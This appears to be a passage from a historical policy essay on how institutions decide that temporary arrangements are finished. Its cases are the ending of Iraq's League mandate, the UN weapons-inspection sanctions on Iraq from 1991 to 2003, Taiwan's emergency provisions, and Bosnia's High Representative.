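The defence test changed most when the Commission applied it. The Commission found that Iraq's own forces could not defend it against a foreign aggressor. It still passed Iraq as able to "stand alone" because League membership would bring some protection and the Anglo-Iraqi treaty of 30 June 1930 would oblige Britain, which had been governing Iraq, to help in a war.

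The treaty also served Britain. It was to run for 25 years from Iraq's admission, let the Royal Air Force keep bases near Basra and west of the Euphrates, and required the two countries to consult each other on foreign policy. History Today's *Creating Iraq's Military State* argues that Iraq still lacked true sovereignty because the treaty kept it dependent on Britain. When the Commission examined the treaty for such a problem, it found some provisions "somewhat unusual" but concluded that they did not explicitly infringe Iraq's independence.

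Rappard saw a similar difficulty with the courts. Britain planned to increase the number of British judges in Iraq, partly to reassure foreigners who were losing special legal privileges. Rappard asked why Iraq needed more British judges if it could stand alone. Humphrys thought the question unfair, since foreigners could not be expected to give up their privileges without a transition. Ruppel pointed out that seven British judges would preside over courts of first instance, but there were 39 such courts. Humphrys replied that there would be six judicial districts instead of three, each with a British president. When another member, Merlin, doubted that so few British judges could guarantee impartial justice, Humphrys answered that he had negotiated the arrangement himself and would not have done so had he thought it inadequate.

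### What the petitioners feared

The Kurdish petitioners complained of ruthless treatment, heavy taxes and Arab officials who governed Kurdish districts. Some wanted an independent Kurdish state under British protection, while one, Tawfiq Wahbi Beg, asked only for considerable autonomy. Britain disputed that the petitioners spoke for most Kurds and denied that anyone had promised them independence or autonomy.

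Rappard accepted many of Britain's answers but drew a different conclusion from the complaints. He reasoned that if Kurds had remained discontented for ten years while Britain restrained the Iraqi government, their discontent might well spread once Britain withdrew. The Commission could have tested this forecast, at least partly, by asking Britain to withdraw its advisers from a few districts for a year or two and sending its own observers, but it had no power to do either.

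Petitions also came on behalf of Iraq's Christians, including the Assyrians. Many Assyrians were refugees from the mountains of south-eastern Turkey, and Britain had recruited some of the men into a force called the Levies, which it used against Kurdish and Arab rebels. Their neighbours associated them with foreign rule. One set of petitions, from a campaigner named Hormuzd Rassam, proposed an enclave in which minorities could govern themselves. The Commission recommended no particular action on this set. It could not tell how far to believe the petitions, but recorded them as further evidence that some members of the minorities feared what would follow the mandate.

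Several members of the Commission had doubts too. The Belgian member, Pierre Orts, questioned Iraq's ability to govern itself, according to JTA's *Palestine to Be Left As Only State Under a Mandate*. He pointed out that Britain's own annual report for 1929 had made many unflattering remarks about the country's leaders.

Some people wanted the League to have its own representative living in Iraq after independence to watch over the minorities. Humphrys objected that Iraqis would see this as an insult to their sovereignty, that the representative would depend on unreliable local interpreters, and that his presence would encourage minorities to see themselves as separate. He told the Commission that Muslims, Christians and Jews had lived together peaceably in Iraq for centuries. The objection about sovereignty had some merit, especially since European powers did not accept such representatives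 at home. But without a representative, the League would have to learn of any abuse from Iraq, Britain or the victims.

### A pledge in place of evidence

In June 1931, Humphrys assured the Commission that if Iraq proved unworthy of the confidence placed in it, "the moral responsibility must rest with His Majesty's Government". The League of Nations recorded that without this assurance, the Commission could not have contemplated ending the mandate.

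A pledge can be good evidence if the person making it will lose something by being wrong. A builder who guarantees a roof for twenty years, for example, has a reason to inspect it first. Britain gave up nothing when Humphrys made his pledge, and the pledge committed it to very little later because it did not specify what would count as failure, who would decide that it had happened, or what Britain would then have to do.

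The Commission did ask Iraq for more concrete guarantees on minorities, foreigners' legal rights, religious freedom, existing debts and treaties, and equal trading terms for League members during a transitional period. The protections for minorities were the most elaborate. Iraq could not change them without the consent of a Council majority. Minorities could petition the League, any Council member could report a violation or the danger of one, and a dispute between Iraq and a Council member could go to the Permanent Court of International Justice, whose ruling would be final.

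The Council agreed to these terms in early 1932, and Iraq made the required declaration on 30 May. Two days later, the Assyrian Levies gave notice that they would resign together because they feared what would happen to their people when British control ended. Britain flew in troops and persuaded most of the Levies to stay. The League's Assembly still admitted Iraq unanimously on 3 October, after a committee had reported that the country met the Council's conditions, according to an editor's note to *The General Principles Governing the Termination of a Mandate*.

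### Simele

Relations between the Assyrians and the new government soon broke down. The Assyrian patriarch, Mar Shimun, wanted official recognition of his authority over his people, and the government detained him in Baghdad when he refused to renounce it. In July 1933, several hundred armed Assyrian men crossed into French-ruled Syria. When many of them returned on 4 August, they fought Iraqi troops at the border, and each side blamed the other for firing first.

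The army then turned on Assyrians who had taken no part in the fighting. On 11 August, in the village of Simele, soldiers with machine guns killed about 300 people, most of them men the authorities had already disarmed. Estimates of the total killed that month range from about 600 to 3,000. Looters also attacked dozens of villages. Crowds in Mosul and Baghdad cheered the returning troops. Their commander, Bakr Sidqi, was promoted, and three years later he led Iraq's first military coup.

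The Commission had asked whether Iraq's army and police were strong enough to keep the peace. The army had that strength at Simele, but its soldiers used it against people they were supposed to protect. The condition on public peace tested the state's power, and only the guarantees dealt with how the state intended to use it.

The guarantees did little. When the Council discussed the killings in October 1933, Iraq's delegate acknowledged that soldiers had committed excesses but opposed an international inquiry. Britain also opposed one, arguing that it might provoke more violence. Britain may have sincerely feared this, but an inquiry would also have examined the advice it had given the League two years earlier. No member of the Council took Iraq to the Permanent Court. The Council instead set up a committee to find a new home for Assyrians who wished to leave. Plans to settle them in Brazil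 and British Guiana failed, about 9,000 people eventually settled in Syria, and most of the rest stayed in Iraq.

Britain had accepted moral responsibility for the outcome, and it contributed to the cost of resettlement. But the League had no way to make Britain do more, and it could not restore the mandate over Iraq, which was now a sovereign member.

The Simele massacre is evidence against the League's finding that the minorities would be safe with a signed declaration and no independent observer. It is weaker evidence that Iraqis should have had to wait longer for independence. Britain had controlled the country for more than a decade without finding a settlement that the Assyrians and their neighbours would accept. Its use of the Levies had made relations worse, and another five years of the same policy might have changed nothing.

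### Why did Britain want to leave?

Historians disagree about Britain's motives. Susan Pedersen's 2010 article "Getting Out of Iraq – in 1932" treats independence as a way for Britain to keep what it valued. The Wilson Center's *Getting Out of Iraq in 1932*, which announces a talk she gave on the subject, describes a bargain with nationalist leaders that let Britain keep important economic concessions and military rights while escaping the League's irritating scrutiny. Meanwhile, the League's experts grew more sceptical that independent statehood would solve the problems they faced.

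Toby Dodge's *Inventing Iraq* (2003) places more emphasis on failure. On his account, British officials did try to build a state that could govern itself, but they misunderstood Iraqi society and never had enough money or political support at home. By the late 1920s, Britain wanted to be rid of the burden and presented a weak state to the League as a finished one.

The two accounts are compatible, since a government can want both to save money and to keep its air bases. Pedersen's account gives anyone assessing a sponsor's assurance a reason to ask what the sponsor will keep after a handover, and Dodge's gives them a reason to ask what it will save. On either account, Britain would probably have vouched for Iraq in 1931 even if Iraq had not been ready, so the Commission should have given Britain's assurance very little weight.

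### South West Africa

Iraq was the only one of the fourteen mandated territories to become an independent state under the League. South West Africa, now Namibia, was at the other extreme. It was a German colony that South Africa had conquered in 1915, and the Covenant put it in a different class from Iraq, which let South Africa govern it as an integral part of its own territory. The promise of tutelage until the people could stand alone did not apply there.

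The inhabitants of South West Africa depended on South Africa, which governed them, even to understand the League's replies. In 1931 members of the Rehoboth community complained that they could not follow the Commission's report on their earlier petition. According to the League of Nations minutes, the remedy was to ask South Africa to explain it to them.

When the League dissolved in 1946, South Africa asked the United Nations for permission to annex the territory. The General Assembly refused. South Africa then declined to place the territory under the UN's new trusteeship system, and in 1949 it stopped sending reports. According to a later United Nations document, the International Court of Justice advised in 1950 that South Africa still had a duty to accept supervision, and that the General Assembly could take over that task from the League. South Africa disregarded the opinion and extended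 apartheid to the territory.

The General Assembly declared the mandate over in 1966, and the Court found South Africa's presence illegal in 1971, but South Africa stayed. It agreed to leave only in 1988, after two decades of guerrilla war, in a settlement that also removed Cuban troops from neighbouring Angola. Namibia became independent on 21 March 1990, almost 44 years after the League closed.

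The conditions of 1931 could not have shortened that wait, because they let the League assess a proposal to end a mandate but did not oblige anyone to make one. Britain asked for an assessment when it wanted to leave Iraq, while South Africa never asked because it wanted to keep its mandate.

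## Why was Iraq never certified as disarmed between 1991 and 2003?

Sixty years after Britain vouched for Iraq's readiness to govern itself, the United Nations had to judge whether Iraq had given up its most dangerous weapons. Unlike the League's advisers, the UN had inspectors in the country who had the right to enter any site they chose. By the end of 1991 Iraq had secretly destroyed most of the weapons it was hiding, and inspectors got rid of most of the others over the next few years. Yet the Security Council never certified that Iraq had disarmed, partly because Iraq had lied and partly because the Council had set a test that was almost impossible to pass. The Council lifted the sanctions only after the invasion in 2003.

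### Three bans, three tests

The UN Security Council banned nearly all trade with Iraq after it invaded Kuwait in August 1990. An American-led coalition drove the Iraqi army out, and on 3 April 1991 *United Nations Security Council Resolution 687* (1991) set the terms of the ceasefire. Within 15 days, Iraq had to declare its chemical, biological and nuclear weapons programmes and its missiles with a range of more than 150 km. It then had to surrender them all for destruction or removal under international supervision. The Council created the United Nations Special Commission (UNSCOM) to handle everything except the nuclear programme, which it assigned to the IAEA. The Council allowed 45 days to plan the work and another 45 to carry it out, so it apparently expected disarmament to take only months.

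The resolution divided the trade embargo into three parts, each with its own test:

| Ban | Test for ending it | If the Council did not agree |
|---|---|---|
| Sales to Iraq, except food and medicine (paragraphs 20 and 21) | Iraq's "policies and practices", including whether it had carried out all relevant resolutions | The ban continued |
| Purchases from Iraq, mainly of oil (paragraph 22) | Completion of every action required on banned weapons, and a plan for compensating Iraq's victims | The ban continued |
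| Arms sales to Iraq (paragraphs 24 and 28) | Iraq's compliance and progress on arms control in the region | The ban continued |

Paragraph 22 mattered most to Iraq because oil earned nearly all its foreign income. It is also the closest thing in the resolution to a proper end condition. The ban would lose its force "upon Council agreement that Iraq has completed all actions" in the six paragraphs on weapons. But the resolution gave no indicator of completion. It did not specify how much of Iraq's past production inspectors had to trace, or how large a gap in the records they could overlook. The inspectors could report their findings, but the Council was the certifier.

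Paragraph 21 required the Council to review the ban on sales to Iraq every sixty days. By March 1997 it had held 36 reviews, according to US Secretary of State Madeleine Albright's *Policy Speech on Iraq* (1997). These reviews were a weaker check than the yearly renewals of US national emergencies, because nobody had to sign anything for the ban to continue.

### The reverse veto

Ending the oil ban required votes in favour from at least nine of the Council's 15 members and no vote against from any of the five permanent members. This rule makes sanctions hard to impose, but it also makes sanctions without an end date hard to remove. Even if the other 14 members had voted that Iraq had disarmed, the United States could have kept the ban in force by itself.

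This was a reverse veto, as the American law professor David Caron called it in 1993. Caron worried that using it to prolong a measure most states no longer supported would damage the Council's legitimacy. He suggested that the Council could agree on a different voting rule for ending a measure when it first adopted the measure. Resolution 687 had no such rule. (The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran later used the reverse veto deliberately, to make sure that old sanctions could return.)

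The reverse veto did make it harder for Iraq to outlast the sanctions. If a simple majority could have lifted them, Iraq might have kept its weapons and waited for enough Council members to lose interest or start wanting its oil.

It's also hard to tell how often the United States needed this power, because a government gains little by proposing to lift sanctions if it knows that the United States will refuse. In a report to Congress in December 1997, President Bill Clinton (1997) wrote that "not one nation" on the Council had questioned the need to continue sanctions when it debated Iraq that October. The members disagreed about whether to add new penalties, and five abstained, including France, Russia and China. But the members' silence on the existing sanctions is weak evidence that they supported them.

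### What Iraq hid and what it destroyed

In its first declaration, in April 1991, Iraq disclosed only some of its chemical weapons and missiles and falsely denied having any biological weapons or a nuclear weapons programme. That summer, it secretly destroyed much of what it had left out. This reduced the danger, but it broke the rule that inspectors had to supervise the destruction and left Iraq with few records to show that the weapons were gone. In March 1992, Iraq began to admit what it had done.

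Inspectors had meanwhile learned about the nuclear programme. In September 1991 an IAEA team found a large cache of documents in Baghdad. Iraqi officials took most of them back by force and kept them for about six hours. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Iraq later said it had used the time to catalogue the reports and remove some of them. The remaining documents still gave the IAEA a detailed picture of the programme.

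The biological programme stayed hidden for much longer. UNSCOM uncovered it partly through trade records, which showed that Iraq had imported about 39 tonnes of the nutrient used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could need. On 1 July 1995, Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents but denied putting them into weapons. Five weeks later Hussein Kamel, Saddam Hussein's son-in-law and the former head of the weapons programmes, defected to Jordan. The Iraqi government, afraid of what he would reveal, led inspectors to crates of documents hidden on a chicken farm. Iraq then admitted that it had filled bombs and missile warheads with biological agents, including anthrax.

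Kamel also told the inspectors that he had ordered the destruction of all the banned weapons. Later investigators found this largely true, but in 1995 UNSCOM could hardly take the word of a man who had spent years organising the deception.

### Proving a negative

After 1995, the inspectors' main task was to prove a negative, that Iraq had no banned weapons left. A single hidden warhead would have shown that Iraq was cheating. But no number of empty warehouses could show that it wasn't, because the weapons might be in the next one. So UNSCOM also worked from Iraq's records. Its final reports included what the British government's Iraq Inquiry calls "material balances", calculations of the following kind:

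unaccounted for = (made + imported) − (used + lost + destroyed)

This is a sensible method, but small errors in large totals can leave an alarming amount unaccounted for. Suppose a country made 100,000 chemical shells and has none left, and its records of what happened to them are accurate to within 1%. Up to 1,000 shells could then appear to be missing.

Iraq's records did not account for all of its chemical bombs. In July 1998, an UNSCOM inspector at air force headquarters in Baghdad found a document listing the chemical bombs Iraq had used in its war with Iran. Iraqi officials took it from her before she could copy it and didn't hand it over until November 2002. It suggested that the air force had dropped about 13,000 bombs between 1983 and 1988, but Iraq had declared 19,500. The difference of 6,500 bombs would have held about 1,000 tonnes of chemical agent. Iraq might have been hiding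 them, or its wartime records might have been incomplete, but taking the document away made hiding look more likely.

The problem affected the four weapons files differently:

| File | What inspectors had established by early 1999 | Main questions still open | What the Iraq Survey Group reported in 2004 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | No sign of any remaining capability to make weapons material | Missing designs and foreign help | The programme ended in 1991 |
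| Missiles | The fate of 817 of 819 imported Scud-type missiles | Warheads, fuel and missiles made in Iraq | No Scuds left, but newer missiles exceeded the 150 km limit |
| Chemical | Destruction of more than 38,000 munitions and 690 tonnes of agent | The 6,500 bombs, and production of the nerve agent VX | No stockpile, and no credible sign of new production after 1991 |
| Biological | Destruction of the main factory in 1996 | How much agent Iraq had made and destroyed | No stockpile, and no active programme after 1996 |

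Inspectors came closest to closing the nuclear file, because making a bomb requires fissile material and large industrial plants, which leave traces that are hard to remove. A biological programme is harder to rule out, because it can start again from a tube of bacteria and equipment that also makes vaccines.

In 1998 the IAEA restated its finding that nothing indicated Iraq could still produce useful amounts of weapons material. The agency had already removed the usable nuclear fuel. But it cautioned that inspectors trying to prove the absence of easily hidden items would inevitably be left with some uncertainty. That caution applies equally to undeclared AI chips.

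Iraq made even the nuclear file harder to close. Late in 1997, five nuclear matters remained open. Iraq claimed that they needed no further clarification but, according to the IAEA (1997), gave no basis for saying so. Inspectors had also just missed 23 days of monitoring because Iraq expelled the Americans among them and the UN withdrew the rest. After returning, the IAEA carried out more than 40 inspections and concluded that Iraq was "highly unlikely" to have done forbidden work during the inspectors' absence (United Nations, *IAEA Calls It 'Highly Unlikely' That Iraq Engaged in Proscribed Activities*, 1997).

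In July 1998 Russia proposed moving the nuclear file to long-term monitoring, but the United States opposed this while questions remained. Even if the proposal had passed, it would not have allowed Iraq to sell more oil, because paragraph 22 required Iraq to complete every action on every kind of weapon first. Closing even three of the files would not have met that condition.

### Would compliance have ended the sanctions?

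Perfect records would have helped Iraq only if the United States had been willing to accept them. On 20 May 1991, less than seven weeks after the Council adopted Resolution 687, President George H. W. Bush promised to abide by the UN's resolutions. But when a reporter then asked whether sanctions could end while Saddam stayed in office, Bush replied that he didn't want to lift them "as long as Saddam Hussein is in power" (Bush, *The President's News Conference With Chancellor Helmut Kohl of Germany*, 1991). Britain took the same position, according to MEES's *US and UK Affirm No Easing of UN Sanctions* (1991).

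In a speech in March 1997, Albright disagreed with countries that wanted to lift sanctions once Iraq had met its obligations on weapons. She argued that Iraq first had to prove its peaceful intentions by complying with every relevant resolution, and that overwhelming evidence showed Saddam's intentions "will never be peaceful". If both claims were true, nothing Saddam did could have satisfied the United States. A new government could have ended Iraq's isolation, but Albright wanted to examine its record on human rights, terrorism and military ambitions first.

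Iraq complained to the Council the next day. The Government of Iraq's *Letter dated 27 March 1997 from the Permanent Representative of Iraq* (1997) says that paragraph 22 required only disarmament, which was true for the oil ban. But paragraph 21, which the letter doesn't mention, let the Council consider Iraq's wider conduct before allowing normal sales to the country. Albright spoke of "sanctions" as if one test applied to all of them. The test in paragraph 21 could also keep growing, because it covered all relevant resolutions and the Council kept adopting more. The Congressional Research Service's *Iraq-Kuwait* collects 39 resolutions from 1992 to 2002, although many only extended existing arrangements.

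A famous remark by Clinton is weaker evidence that the aim had changed. In November 1997, just after the inspectors left, he said that Saddam had ensured sanctions would last "until the end of time or as long as he lasts" (Clinton 1997, *Remarks Prior to Discussions With President Ernesto Zedillo of Mexico*). But moments later he explained that the Council could not ease sanctions while Iraq was out of compliance, which is compatible with lifting them if Iraq complied.

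To see whether such statements could have removed Iraq's reason to comply, let *q* be the chance that sanctions end if Iraq tells the whole truth, and *q*₀ the chance that they end if it doesn't. Let *B* be what Iraq gains when they end, and *C* the cost of telling the truth. Iraq benefits from complying if

(*q* − *q*₀) × *B* > *C*

Suppose *B* is 100, *C* is 30 and *q*₀ is 10%. If *q* is 80%, Iraq can expect to gain 70 from honesty and lose 30, so it should comply. If American statements reduce *q* to 30%, the expected gain falls to 20, and Iraq does better by keeping its secrets. Even then, Iraq should comply if *C* is only 10.

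Saddam seems to have had much to lose from a full confession. After the invasion, American investigators concluded that he had wanted Iran to believe he might still have chemical or biological weapons. Confessing would have ended Iran's uncertainty. It would also have exposed years of lying and given his enemies a new reason to continue the sanctions, a trap that the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer calls the "cheater's dilemma".

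The timing doesn't support the strongest version of the claim. Iraq made its first false declarations in April 1991, before Bush's remark. It accepted long-term monitoring in late 1993 and recognised its border with Kuwait in 1994, although the American position had not softened. Its largest disclosures came in 1995, after UNSCOM had gathered strong evidence and Kamel had defected. Iraq therefore responded to pressure even when Washington offered little in return.

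The claim is more convincing for 1998. Iraq stopped cooperating with new inspections that August and with the remaining monitoring on 31 October, the same day that Clinton signed a law making Saddam's removal American policy. *Washington and Baghdad Agree on One Point* (Shenon, 1998) reports that Iraqi officials blamed their frustration with sanctions. This may have been an excuse, but it was a plausible one after seven years of sanctions. Under the threat of bombing, Iraq withdrew both decisions in mid-November, as Clinton announced in *Remarks on the Situation in Iraq and an Exchange With Reporters* (1998). The threat of force could still win access for the inspectors, but it gave Iraq no reason to expect that cooperation would end the sanctions.

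### The case for keeping the sanctions

The opposing case is also strong. In 1997, UNSCOM's new chairman, Richard Butler, reminded the Council that Iraq had spent about four of the previous six and a half years claiming that it had never had a biological weapons programme, in remarks quoted by Inter Press Service. That September, Iraq submitted a new "full, final and complete" account of its weapons, which UNSCOM found "incomplete", with "significant inaccuracies", according to the Acronym Institute. Iraq had replaced so many earlier "final" declarations that it could not expect inspectors to believe this one.

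Albright argued that Iraq would resume its weapons programmes if it escaped both sanctions and scrutiny. Iraq still had more than 7,500 nuclear scientists and technicians, and inspectors had caught it smuggling in parts for missile guidance. The Iraq Survey Group, which the United States set up after the invasion to look for banned weapons, later gave her argument some support. It concluded that Saddam had meant to regain the ability to make them once sanctions ended, although it found no written plan.

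On other points, the suspicions were wrong. Albright reported that UNSCOM's previous chairman, Rolf Ekeus, thought Iraq very probably still had a working force of Scud missiles, perhaps with chemical or biological warheads, but the Survey Group found none. Ekeus's inference was reasonable given Iraq's record, but a state that has lied before can look guilty even after it has destroyed its weapons.

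Also, the test in paragraph 22 was whether Iraq was disarmed, which is not quite the same as whether it would be dangerous in the future. If the Council had agreed that Iraq was disarmed, Iraq could have sold its oil freely, but the arms embargo and the monitoring would have continued. The United States had reason to doubt that these would be enough. A richer Iraq could have paid smugglers more, and Council members who wanted its business might have resisted punishing it for obstructing inspectors.

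### A reward that could vanish in 120 days

Butler reported in December 1998 that Iraq was still not cooperating fully. The inspectors left, American and British aircraft bombed Iraq for four days, and Iraq then refused to let the inspectors back in. A few weeks later, American newspapers reported that US intelligence had used UNSCOM's operations to eavesdrop on the security services that protected Saddam. The inspectors needed to know about those services too, because they also guarded many of the secrets about hidden weapons. But the reports gave weight to Iraq's complaint that UNSCOM served a government that wanted to overthrow Saddam.

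The Council asked a panel chaired by the Brazilian ambassador Celso Amorim to review what was left to do, and the panel reported in March 1999 (Amorim, 1999, *Letter dated 27 March 1999, from the Chairman of the Panels*). It concluded that "the bulk of Iraq's proscribed weapons has been eliminated", as quoted by Inter Press Service, though important matters remained unresolved. Fourteen of the panel's 20 members came from UNSCOM and the IAEA, so they had little reason to be lenient towards Iraq (Springer, *UN Panel on Iraq Recommends 'Reinforced' Monitoring Regime*). The panel recommended monitoring at least as intrusive as before, with inspectors also pursuing the remaining questions. This was a practical way around the problem of proving a negative, because inspectors would not need to trace every old bomb if they could reliably detect new production.

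In December 1999, the Council took up part of this idea in Resolution 1284. The resolution replaced UNSCOM with the United Nations Monitoring, Verification and Inspection Commission (UNMOVIC), led by the Swedish diplomat Hans Blix. It also offered Iraq its first reward for partial progress. If Iraq cooperated in all respects for 120 days after the new monitoring system was working, and made progress on the main unanswered questions, the Council intended to suspend the bans on civilian trade, though not on arms.

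The suspension of sanctions would have lasted only 120 days at a time, and the Council would have had to approve each extension. The United States could have vetoed any extension, so it would have kept its control over Iraq's trade. An adverse report from the inspectors would also have ended the suspension after five working days unless the Council decided otherwise. Few companies would have invested in Iraqi oilfields under these terms.

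France, Russia and China abstained on the resolution, and Iraq rejected it. Iraq also had less need of the offer by then because it was earning large sums from smuggled oil.

The only relief Iraq had accepted was the oil-for-food programme, which from December 1996 let it sell some oil under UN control to pay for civilian supplies. Albright stressed that the programme was unrelated to when the wider sanctions would end, so Iraq could not get more of this relief by disarming. Yet the Council could have used the programme as a reward, or reduced the sanctions step by step under paragraph 21.

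Ordinary Iraqis bore much of the harm from the stalemate. Sanctions and war damage ruined the economy, and the Iraqi government made matters worse by refusing for years to accept an oil-for-food arrangement. However, one famous estimate of the harm was false. A 1999 survey by UNICEF and the Iraqi government suggested that child mortality had more than doubled, which implied about 500,000 additional deaths, but several surveys after the invasion found no such rise. Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli compared the surveys in 2017 and concluded that the Iraqi government had manipulated the earlier data. The false figure did much to turn opinion against the sanctions, so the Council was deciding with bad evidence about the harm caused by delay as well as about the weapons.

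### The inspectors return

Inspections resumed on 27 November 2002, after the United States threatened to invade and Resolution 1441 gave Iraq a final opportunity to comply. The four-year gap had made the work harder, as Amorim's panel had warned. In just under four months, UNMOVIC carried out 731 inspections at 411 sites. It found a few empty chemical warheads and no stockpile. It also judged that one of Iraq's new missiles could fly more than 150 km, and Iraq destroyed about 70 of them under supervision.

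Iraq tried belatedly to prove what it had destroyed in 1991. Its workers dug up fragments of biological bombs, and it proposed testing the soil at a site where it claimed to have poured away its anthrax. Blix doubted that the tests would be conclusive, because even a good estimate of how much Iraq had dumped there would be open to interpretation. On 7 March 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei, the head of the IAEA, reported that he had found no evidence of a revived nuclear programme. Blix told the Council the same day that the remaining disarmament tasks would take months.

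Resolution 1284 required UNMOVIC to define precisely what Iraq still had to do. Blix presented the list on 19 March 2003, 12 years after the ceasefire. By then the inspectors had left, and President George W. Bush had given Saddam 48 hours to leave the country. The invasion began within hours of Blix's presentation, and Iraq could no longer have prevented it by completing the list.

### An end without a certificate

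In Resolution 1483 of 22 May 2003, the Council lifted all trade sanctions on Iraq except those on arms. It had not found that Iraq had disarmed, and the resolution reaffirmed that Iraq still had to meet its disarmament obligations. But Iraq's government had changed, as the elder Bush had wanted in 1991.

The Iraq Survey Group had more than a thousand staff, captured documents and senior officials in custody, all advantages that UNSCOM lacked. Its main report, led by former UNSCOM deputy chairman Charles Duelfer, still wasn't published until September 2004. The report found no stockpiles of banned weapons and concluded that Iraq had destroyed its undeclared chemical weapons in 1991. In a March 2005 addendum, Duelfer could not completely rule out that some material had gone to Syria before the war, though he thought an official transfer unlikely.

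Between 2004 and 2011, American troops also found about 5,000 old chemical munitions, mostly corroded and made before 1991. Some could still injure the soldiers who handled them, but they were not evidence of a new programme. If the Council had required Iraq to account for every shell, even a government that wanted to comply would have failed.

UNMOVIC continued to exist but could not inspect Iraq. Its staff in New York studied satellite images and kept the archives until 29 June 2007, when the Council ended both its mandate and the IAEA's special mandate in Iraq with Resolution 1762. Russia abstained, objecting that the Council was closing the matter without a proper answer about Iraq's weapons. In 1991 the Council had allowed 45 days for disarming Iraq, but the last restrictions under Resolution 687 on weapons of mass destruction and missiles remained until December 2010.

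## Why do emergency institutions declare their work unfinished?

In the dispute over Iraq's weapons, the Security Council was at least separate from the sanctioned government it judged. Taiwan's presidents, by contrast, held emergency powers for decades under a rule that let them decide whether the emergency was over. Other temporary institutions have outlasted their expected terms despite reviews by outside experts or a list of tasks set by their founders. People remember these institutions because they lasted so long, so a few famous cases can't show how common the pattern is. But they can help show whether a delay came from an end condition too vague to apply or from a danger that remained.

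### Taiwan's "communist rebellion"

In April 1948, when China's Nationalist government was losing a civil war to the Communists, its National Assembly added Temporary Provisions to the constitution that gave the president emergency powers during "the period of communist rebellion". The president could declare the period over on his own initiative or at the legislature's request. If the rebellion was still going on, the Assembly would meet by 25 December 1950 to decide whether to keep the provisions. By then the government had fled to Taiwan, and too few members had followed it to hold the meeting. When the Assembly met in 1954, it left the provisions in force.

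In 1960 Taiwan's National Assembly exempted the president from the two-term limit for as long as the Communist rebellion lasted, and gave him alone the power to declare it over. Chiang Kai-shek could therefore stay in office by never declaring it over, and he remained president until he died in 1975. The Assembly's members had a similar interest. Most represented mainland districts, where the government could no longer hold elections, so they kept the seats they had won in 1947.

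The government argued in its defence that the war had never ended. Communist artillery fired hundreds of thousands of shells at the Nationalist-held island of Kinmen in 1958 and kept shelling it every other day until the start of 1979, though by then the shells mostly carried propaganda leaflets. The continuing conflict was a good reason to keep an army, but it doesn't explain why the president needed unlimited terms.

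Taiwan ended its state of emergency although the Communists had never surrendered and remained a military danger. In March 1990, students occupied a square in Taipei to demand democratic reform, including the repeal of the emergency provisions. The National Assembly repealed them in April 1991, and President Lee Teng-hui declared the period of rebellion over from 1 May. Lee had stopped treating the government in Beijing as a rebellion, but it still governed the mainland and claimed Taiwan, and it fired missiles into the sea around the island in 1995 and 1996.

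Venice's Council of Ten was supposed to last only a few months. The republic created it in July 1310, after a failed coup led by the nobleman Bajamonte Tiepolo, to deal with the surviving plotters. The Great Council, the nobles' assembly, renewed it repeatedly and made it permanent in the 1330s, and it lasted until the republic fell in 1797. Members served for one year and couldn't serve two terms in a row, so officials' wish to keep their posts can't fully explain why it lasted. The nobles who renewed it also had real plots to fear. In 1355 the Ten had the doge, Marino Faliero, beheaded for conspiring to seize absolute power.

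### Bosnia's five objectives and two conditions

The Dayton Peace Agreement, which ended the war in Bosnia in 1995, created a High Representative to oversee its civilian side. The holder of this office can impose laws and dismiss officials, and the Peace Implementation Council, a group of governments and international organisations, chooses who holds it, as Xinhua's *International body fails to agree on new BiH High Representative* (2026) explains. In 2006 the Council's Steering Board planned to close the office by the middle of 2007, and then postponed the closure by a year. In February 2008 it gave up on dates and adopted a list of requirements known as "5+2":

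| Requirement | Position |
|---|---|
| Divide public property between the state and lower levels of government | Not met |
| Settle the ownership of military property | Not met, although the state has registered some sites |
| Complete an arbitration award on Brčko, a district that both halves of the country claimed | Largely met; the international supervisor suspended his work in 2012 |
| Make public finances sustainable, with a fiscal council and a permanent formula for sharing tax revenue | Partly met; the council dates from 2008, but disputes over the revenue continue |
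| Entrench the rule of law, through two strategies and a law on aliens and asylum | Bosnia adopted all three measures by the end of 2008 |
| Sign a Stabilisation and Association Agreement with the European Union | Met in June 2008 |
| Receive a positive assessment from the Steering Board, based on "full compliance with the Dayton Peace Agreement" | Not met |

The last requirement leaves nearly everything to the Board's judgement. It doesn't specify how serious a breach must be to count, or how long compliance must last. Read literally, it may be impossible to meet without amending part of the Dayton agreement itself. Bosnia's constitution, which is part of the agreement, gives the European Convention on Human Rights priority over all other law, but it also reserves the country's three-member presidency for Bosniaks, Croats and Serbs. In 2009 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that this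 restriction violated the rights of Dervo Sejdić, who is Roma, and Jakob Finci, who is Jewish.

So far the office has stayed open because Bosnia's politicians haven't met the much clearer property objectives, not because of this vagueness. The country consists of two largely self-governing entities, and the leaders of the Serb-majority one, Republika Srpska, insist that the entities own the public land on their territory. Bosnia's Constitutional Court has ruled that the land belongs to the state. Republika Srpska's leaders want the office closed but would have to compromise on property to meet its conditions. Politicians who see the High Representative as protection against secession have less reason to help close the office.

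The office may also have delayed its own closure by giving local politicians less reason to compromise. If a foreign official will impose an unpopular law, they can avoid voting for it and then complain about him. In 2003 the analysts Gerald Knaus and Felix Martin compared the office's powers to those of a British viceroy in India and argued that these powers were holding back Bosnian democracy.

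The danger has persisted too. In 2023 Republika Srpska's assembly voted to stop applying the Constitutional Court's rulings. Christian Schmidt, High Representative since 2021, announced his resignation in May 2026. His office said he had hoped to leave with the 5+2 programme complete and the office closed (Karadza 2026, *OHR potvrdio da Christian Schmidt napušta poziciju visokog predstavnika u BiH*). The office regarded its work as essential because Bosnia still hadn't carried out key reforms.

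Some of Schmidt's predecessors disagree. Carl Bildt, the first High Representative, wrote that after 30 years the office was no longer useful and Bosnia needed a new initiative, according to tportal's *Schmidt potvrdio ostavku, Dodik likuje*. *Bosnien bald ohne Schiedsrichter?* (Ferstl, 2026) reports that Wolfgang Petritsch, an Austrian diplomat who held the post around the turn of the century, has also questioned whether it should exist. Their criticism is more credible because they no longer have a stake in the office, but neither will be responsible if closing it goes badly.

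The sponsors have since reduced the office's power without closing it. The United States wanted an Italian successor to Schmidt, while European governments preferred a French one. On 30 June the Steering Board made Schmidt's deputy, Louis Crishock, acting High Representative. An analyst quoted in European Western Balkans' *Ćerimagić* (2026) says Crishock may use his executive powers only if someone threatens the Dayton agreement or the office's earlier decisions, and only with the sponsors' explicit support. Radio Slobodna Evropa's *Vijeće za provođenje mira u BiH i dalje bez dogovora* reports that a third meeting, on 14 July, failed to choose a permanent successor, so the office remained open under Crishock. The disagreement between the United States and Europe changed the mandate more than anything Bosnia did to meet the requirements.

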